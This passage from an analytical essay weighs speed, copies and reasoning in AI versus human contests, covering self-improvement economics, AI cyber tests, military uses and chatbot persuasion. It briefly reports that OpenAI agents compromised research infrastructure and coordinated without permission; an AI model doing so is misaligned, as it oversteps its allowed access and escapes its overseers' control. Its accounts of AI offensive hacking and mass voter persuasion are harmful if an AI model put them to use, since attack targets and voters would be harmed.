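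However, the model ends after each person has had one idea. Scientists build on one another's ideas, so a community can eventually reach theories that none of its members could have reached from scratch. This makes humanity stronger than the model implies, provided it has decades to work.

### A model of competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) explains in more detail what groups gain, using an economic model that separates competence from coordination. Competence is skill at the work itself, and it raises each worker's output by the same proportion whatever the group's size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a group can usefully grow.

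In their main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. To find a team's competence, the economists average its members' scores for each skill and take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which stays low if either is low. A coder alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", because the team has an all-round ability that none of its members has.

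For a team of *m* workers with competence *L* and average coordination *c*,

output per worker = *L* × e<sup>1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*c* − 1</sup>

The middle term is the benefit of dividing the work more finely, which is large at first and then levels off. When *c* is below 1, the last term is the cost of splitting attention among more colleagues, which keeps growing. Output per worker is highest where the benefit of one more member equals the cost, at

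best size = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, which gives a best team size of 6. The best size would be about 16 at a score of 0.9, 174 at 0.99 and 1,749 at 0.999. The formula doesn't include competence, so more skilful workers produce more, but their best team size is the same.

| Team | Competence | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
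| Six coders | 1.8 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Three coders and three writers | 5 | 13.8 | 82.7 |
| The same six and a coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 | 91.0 |
| Six coders and six writers | 5 | 13.2 | 158.9 |

The twelve specialists in the last row would produce 165.3 if they split into two teams of six. The coordinator scores only 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination, and adds more than 8 to the team's total. Krush had a similar role in the game against Kasparov, where she made the others' work more useful even though she was not the strongest player on her side.

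An AI that scored 3 at both skills would have higher competence than any of these people, but with the same coordination, each copy would produce less than each worker on the mixed teams. If it scored 6 at both, each copy would produce more, even though the coders would still be better at coding and the writers at writing. In this model, people can therefore lose their advantage well before an AI beats every specialist.

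When coordination is below 1, output per worker can never exceed about 5.75 times competence, and an industry grows by adding more teams of limited size. Above 1, the benefit each worker gets from extra colleagues outweighs the attention they take up, so a larger group always produces more per worker. At 1.1, for example, making an already large group ten times larger raises output per worker by about 26%. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm would end up with nearly all the production, even if each copy had only modest skills, though human firms could survive in smaller markets.

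Imas and colleagues think people stay below 1 because their attention is limited, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of an AI may escape these limits, but AI teams still coordinate badly, and it is unclear whether they will ever pass 1.

The economists chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make forecasts, and they call its output formula a little "ad hoc". In the model, one mind working alone, with a coordination score of 0.75, would need a competence of about 41 to match the output of the mixed team of six. But the amount a group produces is a poor guide to who would win some contests. A chess team, for example, gains nothing from producing six times as many moves if its opponent's one move is better.

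### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to beat ten years' work by tens of thousands of organised experts, and to do so in about a tenth of the time. In ten years, 30,000 experts would do 300,000 years of work. A single mind of human ability would have to run 300,000 times as fast as a person to do that much thinking in one year, before counting anything the experts gain from their different specialities.

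Kasparov would fall far short of this standard, and so would a large corporation, which is only about as big as the group it would have to beat. A system might meet the standard and still lose to a present-day organisation with good AI, because the imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues fixed a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and could otherwise meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. However, the standard is harder to meet in one respect, because the imaginary experts are well coordinated and real ones often are not.

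Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this definition aside partly because people with AI tools might keep improving too, which could make it much harder to meet.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the human side

People differ from one another more than copies of one model do, so they are less likely to share a blind spot. These differences help only if the group can use them, as the theorems on voting and diversity suggest. On move 54, three of the World's coaches had better ideas than Krush's, but their disagreement did not save the game.

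People also control the institutions through which most power operates. In Arbital's account, corporations behave partly because they face equally capable governments, rivals and trading partners, and because courts can punish executives personally. An AI that needed suppliers, customers and permits would face some of the same pressure, though the threat of prison would not deter it. Yudkowsky doubts that this would restrain a much stronger mind for long. If it could design its own organisms or tiny machines, it might no longer need anyone's cooperation. The protection institutions give therefore depends on how soon an AI could do without them.

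AI tools could help people more than either of these, because they can improve as fast as the opponent. If the human side has a model nearly as good as its opponent's, extra copies or longer reasoning may close the gap. But tools can also mislead people who cannot check their output. The World used chess programs throughout its game, and according to Nielsen, Kasparov thought relying on them too much had probably misled the team at one point. The programs of 1999 played endgames badly.

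Slow decisions are a more serious weakness. Miles compares a corporation to a computer disk sent by post, which carries an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive. A corporation can do a great deal of thinking in a month, but it usually reacts more slowly than the people in it. This weakness did not show in the game against Kasparov because both sides had a day per move. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a person would have experienced each of those days as nearly three years.

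Conflicting aims also slow a group down. The World's analysts had to find a good move and then persuade thousands of strangers to vote for it, while a few members tried to sabotage the game. Companies have milder versions of this problem. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of being sued, and managers may resist methods that would expose their bad forecasts.

Persuading a large group also tends to make its plans public. Kasparov could read the World's analysis before choosing his moves, but the World could not see his. Organisers of some later games gave the crowd a private forum, but a democracy that has to debate its policies in the open can keep only part of its planning private.

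## Can an advantage of one kind be turned into another?

Bostrom claims that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. This is easiest to believe of a mind that starts with better reasoning. If it finds a way to run on a third of the computing power, its owner can run three times as many copies on the same machines. According to Genewein and colleagues, people have already been cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third every year. A better model also earns more money, which buys more hardware.

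Speed or numbers are harder to turn into quality. An owner with fast hardware or many copies of a model can train the next model on the current one's best work, or use the copies as AI researchers.

### Training on one's own best work

DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose Go ratings rose so steeply with thinking time, learned in this way in 2017. It began with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to search 800 lines of play, which usually produced a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program played games against itself like this, and training then adjusted the network to bring its first suggestions closer to the moves found by the search, and its estimates closer to the games' results. The improved network then guided a better search,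 which supplied better moves to learn from.

Each round turned thinking time into better judgement. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, the program's immediate predecessor, at 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first suggestion. The first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with a long search. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero's network could play almost as well without search.

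Developers now use a similar loop for reasoning models. Many copies of a model attempt each problem, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that passes a verifier, and the developer then gives the new model harder problems. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that today's "thinking" models already improve their successors by producing training data.

Unlike AlphaZero, language models could not start from nothing. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win. But a model that writes random tokens will practically never solve a mathematics problem, so it has no successes to learn from. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives this as the reason the method could not work until base models had learned enough from human text. It dates the change to 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

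The gain can be large when easier problems lead up to harder ones. Suppose a problem requires two ideas, and a model has a 1 in 500 chance of producing each. It would need about 250,000 attempts on average. But 2,000 attempts at an easier problem that requires only one of the ideas have a 98% chance of yielding at least one success. If training on those successes raises the model's chance of producing each idea to one half, it will solve the original problem in about one of every four attempts. The model then needs a few thousand attempts in total instead of 250,000, and every later copy benefits from the training.

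### Where the loop stalls

The loop stalls if there are no easier problems to learn from. Sun and colleagues' model learned nothing from its puzzles until the researchers gave it partial credit. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the loop often stops early, after making the model more reliable at problems it could already solve if given enough attempts.

It also stalls without a good verifier. In Go, the rules determine the winner instantly and without error. A developer who has no such test could keep the answers that most copies agree on, but the copies share mistakes, and training on those answers would reinforce the mistakes in the next model.

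A test that sometimes accepts wrong answers causes a similar problem. If 5% of attempts are right and another 2% are wrong but pass, 29% of the solutions the developer keeps are wrong. Suppose training on these solutions makes both right answers and wrong answers that pass ten times as common. The model is now right half the time, but one attempt in five is a wrong answer that passes. More rounds with the same test cannot remove these errors, because the model is still trained on answers that pass the test.

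Some outcomes can be judged reliably only after years, such as whether a treaty will hold. A developer could have copies of an AI negotiate in a simulation, but they would learn to succeed in the simulation, whether or not it resembled real diplomacy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly objects to the idea that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. He argues that self-improvement stalls without a source of real problems, which the world supplies only over time.

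Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI systems improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones do not. The economists think this acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

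Even within AI research, progress might come in spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to nothing, the total would fall only by half, which is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of time.

### From more researchers to a better model

Copies can also do AI research, and here the verifier is an experiment. In the standard economic model, let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *N* the number of researchers. Then

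growth rate of *S* ∝ *N*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *S*<sup>*β*</sup>

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It would be 1 if twice as many researchers made twice as much progress, and it is lower if they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. *β* measures how fast ideas become harder to find, as in the AI Futures Project's model of research taste.

| *λ* | Progress with 10 times as many researchers | With 100 times as many | With 10,000 times as many |
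|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as fast | 40 times | About 1,600 times |

These are the speeds at the start. They fall as *S* rises, unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. Thorstad's argument uses its finding that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold.

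Whether AI research slows down too depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of the transistor count. Chips didn't design their own successors, so these gains didn't add to the research effort.

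AI software might. If better software lets the same hardware run proportionally more AI researchers, *N* rises in step with *S*, and the model becomes

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>

Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, so the tenth takes less than a month. If *β* is 1 instead, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes seven and a half years.

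### Are the returns high enough for a runaway?

When progress is steady, the ratio of *λ* to *β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so we can tell which of the two parameters is larger without measuring each separately. Eth and Davidson (2025) used this method in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field and compared it with gains in several areas of AI. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a system of a given standard fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level between 2012 and 2017.

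They concluded that software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, so the returns to research may be high enough for runaway improvement. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months, without new hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues count computers as well as people as research effort, and get a lower return. By their rough figures, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, a ratio of 1. They also estimate how much a better model adds to research effort, measuring the model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their estimates, tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. To sustain an acceleration without more staff or hardware, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least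 15%, which would roughly triple it over seven points. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, so seven points slightly less than double it.

The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and the gain per point has been increasing. Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) lists several things that could make an acceleration die out, but it finds overwhelming evidence for none of them and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Naam (2026) draws on the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

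Watching the pace of progress won't settle the disagreement soon. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that an AI system could begin to amplify its own improvement before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without this amplification.

The most common objection to a runaway based on software alone is that researchers won't have enough computers for experiments. If every idea needs a test on thousands of chips, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute. They can in the paper's basic model, but not in a second model that accounts for the need for the largest experiments to grow with the largest AI systems.

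Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute will slow progress but note that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a later reply to the objection, argues that there is a good chance compute won't slow such an explosion until its late stages. AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They expected compute to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, though AI could choose and design experiments better and run more of them at small scale. They thought progress might be two to 20 times as fast.

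### Trammell's ceiling

The standard model assumes that adding enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) calls this implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements, one after another.

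Trammell therefore proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to divide, coordinate and combine their work. He calls that ability parallelisation technology. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to a million. The standard model predicts progress 100 times as fast. In Trammell's model, if the laboratory can use only 10,000 researchers at once, progress is ten times as fast and the other 990,000 add nothing.

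Better tools can increase how much work a project can do in parallel. An accurate simulator of a factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software for running teams of agents already lets one project use more compute at once. What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly such tools improve.

| How fast the ceiling rises | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
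| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | The ceiling makes no difference, and the standard prediction holds |
| Faster than the technology itself improves, but slower than the supply of research effort | A runaway still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

If Trammell is right, Eth and Davidson's comparison of growth rates can rule out a runaway but cannot establish one. He thinks research has usually had too few people to reach the ceiling, so past data would be little help in estimating it.

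AI research has long chains of dependent steps. Each update in a training run starts from the result of the last, so more chips can run more experiments side by side but can shorten each one only up to a point. A laboratory also can't try every possible model at once, because even if each weight were a single bit, a model with ten trillion weights would have 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible versions.

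Shared blind spots further limit what a group of copies can achieve. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. He also expects a large one-time gain from automation, since copies are easier to coordinate than people.

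Trammell's argument applies only to the benefit of adding more researchers. Better research taste could speed up progress even in a laboratory where another researcher wouldn't help, so a team at this ceiling would still gain from each improvement in its model. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving progressively larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

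### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

Naam's comparison for OpenAI, the closest thing to a measurement inside a leading company, shows 124 times the tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times the experiments. If we treat tokens as researchers and experiments as progress, *λ* would be about 0.1, and 100 times as many researchers would make progress only 1.6 times as fast.

The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Its text gives neither ratio, so Naam presumably took them from its charts. The text reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day by mid-August. Willison describes the chart of this spending as staying near zero through February and reaching about $50 in April and $150 in June. If spending rose in proportion to token use, a 124-fold rise to $600 would have started from about $5.

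The ratio is a poor measure of how much labour was added because it starts from such a small base. OpenAI also reports that its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total research labour would have grown about fourfold since the start of the year, when agents did little. If fourfold labour produced 1.6 times as many experiments, *λ* would be about a third.

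Neither estimate is reliable, because the number of experiments doesn't measure progress. A laboratory with better judgement might run fewer experiments and learn more. OpenAI's supply of compute also grew, which may account for some of the extra experiments. But the figures show that a huge increase in one input can lead to only a slight increase in activity at the next stage of research.

One reason for this is that agents still need people. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents spent very little of their output on high-level planning. Agents are also much better at some jobs than at others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a news article on later OpenAI data, that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but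 failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference. Cunningham and colleagues had expected AI to help most where results are easy to check, and gave optimising inference as an example. Evidently, easy checking isn't enough if agents rarely produce work that passes.

### How long would conversion take?

The time each trip round the loop takes may matter as much as the returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time, and shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth that does not head towards infinity in this way could still be faster than exponential. In the earlier example with *β* at 0.25, the tenth doubling had to happen in under a month. If training a new model takes three months, that schedule is impossible unless the efficiency gains also shorten training, which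 Eth and Davidson expect them to do.

Safety and security work can also lengthen the loop. In July 2026, after OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, and compute for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. Most of the compute moved to other models, so research continued, but more of it was on models weaker than the company's best.

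The fully automated loop does not yet exist. OpenAI says it now has the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) predicted in May that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though perhaps not yet one of the best models.

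Suppose one side has a hundred times as many copies, and its rival has a model that is a year of ordinary research ahead. The first side uses its copies for research, then needs three months to train a new model. If *λ* is 0.5, the research takes about five weeks and the new model is ready after 18 weeks. If *λ* is 0.2, the research takes 21 weeks and the model is ready after 34. Both scenarios assume that the rival doesn't improve its model and that the copies have enough hardware for their experiments.

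A wait of 18 or 34 weeks matters little in a competition that lasts ten years, such as building up an industry. But in a cyberattack that is over in a weekend, the side with more copies must fight with the model it has, so Bostrom's indirect reach doesn't help it. Research also needs the same hardware as the contest. Diminishing returns to extra copies make this less of a problem, since a side that sends half its copies to fight would keep 71% of its research pace if *λ* is 0.5, and 87% if *λ* is 0.2.

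The side with the better model can make the same calculation. If it expects its rival to catch up in 18 weeks, it has a reason to use its advantage before then, even if it would otherwise prefer to wait.

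## Which advantages count in cyber conflict, war, research and politics?

An advantage that decides one contest may be almost worthless in another. Whether speed, copies or better reasoning matters most depends largely on four features of the contest: whether a side can divide the work, whether it can check the results, whether it loses by waiting, and whether its opponent adapts.

### Four features of a contest

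Copies help most when the work divides easily. A thousand copies can search a thousand buildings, but they can't usefully split the work of writing one sentence to a hostile head of state.

A side that can check its results can compensate for a weaker model by making many attempts. Without a check, it has to trust the model's judgement, so better reasoning matters more. The check also has to come while there is still time to try something else, and a general finds out whether a plan of attack was good only by carrying it out.

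Speed matters when waiting is a disadvantage, as it is when the first to act wins, but much less when nothing happens until a fixed date, such as an election.

War differs from engineering because the enemy adapts. An enemy who finds a blind spot that ten thousand copies share can exploit it in all of them. Checks also go out of date. A detector that passed every test in March may fail in April because the enemy has changed its camouflage. Against an opponent who adapts, better reasoning, or at least variety, is therefore more valuable than identical copies.

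### Cyber operations

Looking for one careless organisation among many is almost ideal work for copies of an AI, because an attacker can assign each target to a different copy, can easily tell when one succeeds, and loses little when one fails.

Recent attacks fit this description because AI's gains were in speed and numbers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November that it had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. AI agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. Copies of an agent can try every target on a list, whereas a person would give up after a few dozen failures. But the agents exploited no new weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new abilities. They were also easy to detect, and ordinary good practice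 would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

Better reasoning matters more against organisations that have already fixed their careless mistakes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks to judge Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

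Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered organisations up to $100 million of free use to help secure their software, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

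Finding flaws may be easier to divide among copies than carrying out an attack, which would explain the difference. A thousand copies can each read a different part of a program, while the steps of an attack usually depend on one another. Epoch AI did not test this explanation. The review is also compatible with the NCSC's warning, because the attackers described in the warning mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and their targets had neglected basic precautions.

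Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since compared models on a much harder target. Zero Energy, a simulated company network, took five months to build and has strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

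The newest model was also the quickest. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the time saved may have come from wasting fewer steps rather than from greater speed.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that extra copies of it would be useless. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an 89% chance of failing twelve times in a row, but a few hundred copies would probably succeed at least once. Running more copies also multiplies the value of a better model. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

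Some real networks would be harder to attack, though. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that a mistake in the network's setup gave them a better starting position than intended. Automated protection was running, but neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. The test therefore left out two of the four features, since delay did not disadvantage the models and no opponent adapted. If a security team noticed an intruder after 20 hours, taking 15 hours rather than 43 could decide whether the attack succeeded.

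Defenders can use copies to find flaws too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. As of 3 November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. But every fix has to reach the machines that need it, and people have to check many of the reported flaws. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws AI models flagged at the security firm Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, though the rate fell after the company trained the model on its own systems. In September a senior NCSC official warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

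Attackers need only one opening. Suppose a network has 100 flaws and the defenders' copies of an AI model find and fix 95. An attacker with an even chance of finding each of the other five will find at least one 97% of the time. But if both sides use the same model, the attacker's copies will probably miss the flaws that the defenders' copies missed. Correlated errors make a vote less reliable, but here they protect the defender, unless the attacker's model is better or just different.

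Large numbers of copies can also endanger their owner, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when some of its agents had coordinated without permission.

### War

In a few parts of war, people barely have time to think. If a ship first detects a sea-skimming missile 30 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 33 seconds at three times that speed. Navies automated some defences long before modern AI. Since 1980 the United States Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for a person to decide. Its engineers planned its responses in advance, so a fast general-purpose mind would add most in an attack they had not foreseen.

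Fast thinking saves little time when forces move slowly. A fleet that sails 10,000 kilometres at 37 kilometres per hour needs more than 11 days. If its staff plan the voyage in a minute instead of a day, it arrives about 8% sooner. Fast thinking matters more with aircraft, artillery and drones, which can act within minutes or hours of an order, because a headquarters that decides sooner may hit a target before it moves.

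Surveillance is easy to divide among copies, since each can watch a different camera, but false alarms are a serious problem when targets are rare. Suppose an army has images of a million vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. Its model recognises 99% of the launchers but also mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It finds 99 launchers and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are wrong. Extra copies would get through the images sooner but make mostly the same mistakes. If the model mistook only one in 10,000 of the other vehicles for a launcher, about half its alarms would be correct, and a different kind of sensor could check them. The enemy will also build decoys to fool whichever model the army uses.

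Planning a campaign depends more on judgement. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army in south-east England to convince German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces around Calais for weeks after the landings. The deception needed many people to fake radio traffic and build dummy equipment, but it worked largely because it confirmed what a few commanders already believed.

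The Allies could not test the deception beforehand. Copies of an AI could play through thousands of simulated campaigns, but the simulated enemy would have only the beliefs its designers gave it. Historical records may not help much either. Reed argues that for most tasks, models learn from writing that describes the task without recording how people did it, and compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

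### Weapons research and other research

Researchers can have many copies of an AI each examine a different weapon design. Checking the designs is harder. A computer can test guidance software in seconds, but researchers have to run a new engine or fly a new aircraft to test it.

Better reasoning can replace some of these tests. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, trusted their simpler uranium design so much that the United States used it without a full test. They were less sure of the plutonium bomb, so they exploded one in the desert first. But insight alone could not have produced the uranium and plutonium. Most of the project's money went to the plants that made them, and only about 4% to the laboratory that designed the bombs.

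Some designs also have to be tested against a real opponent. Reed doubts that any AI company has data that could show which of several drones would contribute most to Ukraine's war effort. A drone that flies perfectly on a test range may be useless a month later if the enemy has learned to jam its signals.

Civilian research has the same division between easy and difficult checks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected leading AI agents' papers, although the *TASTE* study found that experts often disagree about research proposals. The agents dated from July 2026 or earlier, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer ones.

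If the gap persists, a country with many copies of a good model could make rapid progress on software, codes and simulations, but much slower progress on questions such as what kind of weapon the next war will require. Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does. In medicine, for example, they note that faster drug discovery still leaves years of clinical trials, and they ask how trials could become faster. Armies similarly have to build factories and train crews before they can use a new design. Research on AI itself may have an effect sooner, because better software can be used immediately in further research.

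### Politics and diplomacy

The work of persuading an electorate divides into millions of separate conversations. Talking to ten million voters for six minutes each would take a million hours, or 500 years of full-time work for one canvasser. With enough hardware, copies of an AI could do it in a day if the voters agreed to talk.

Several experiments have tested how persuasive such conversations are. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes one in which chatbots argued for one side or the other before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the American version had more than 2,300 participants, and that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In *Benchmarking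 Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared 19 models on 707 political issues to find what makes them persuasive. The largest model was more than ten thousand times the scale of the smallest. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it how to, increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. This suggests that mass persuasion depends more on specific training and the number of conversations than on general intelligence, although size is only a rough guide to how well a model reasons.

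A 3.9-point shift in attitude does not mean a 3.9% shift in votes, but a small shift in votes can decide a close election. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote, a million conversations would change 10,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Getting people's attention is the harder problem for a campaign, because the volunteers in these experiments had agreed to talk, whereas most voters can close the window. A rival campaign can also run its own chatbots, and the two campaigns' effects may largely cancel out.

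Diplomacy often depends on a few people, and nobody can run experiments on them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy doubted that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would remove his missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador who knew Khrushchev personally, thought Khrushchev might accept if he could say he had saved Cuba. The next day, after Kennedy had also privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw. A thousand copies of an AI could have drafted many more letters, but Kennedy could send only one and had no way to test the others.

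The experiments on voters average the responses of thousands of strangers, so they do not measure this kind of insight. An argument that moves the average voter by four points may have no effect on a particular president.

### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range planning. They accept that AI may surpass people at hacking, engineering and much of science. But they argue that outcomes further in the future depend more on chance and on the choices of many other people, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite weather forecasting and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions that are neither easy nor hopeless.

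This limit can be severe. If small errors in a forecast double every month, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as accurately extends the forecast by only about ten months.

Training an AI to carry out long plans is also difficult. If every step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one 50-step attempt in 200 reaches the end, so an AI that learns by trial and error has very few successes to learn from. An AI learning chess can return to an earlier position and try a different move, but a government cannot go back and retry a decision.

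Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7 and doctors 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

The scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Executives' average scores rise with the size of their company, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. Boards also look for experience, contacts and charm, so they will seldom find everything they want in the person with the highest score, even if intelligence helps. We also cannot infer from the data what a mind well outside the human range would do.

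A reader objected to the essay's division of jobs into short-term and long-term ones. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, whereas many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election. If science is long-range work, the high scores of people in intellectual professions count against the argument. Another reader replied that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that people cannot match. That is true, but the AI would also have to recognise the strategy in advance, which Barak and Edelman consider very difficult.

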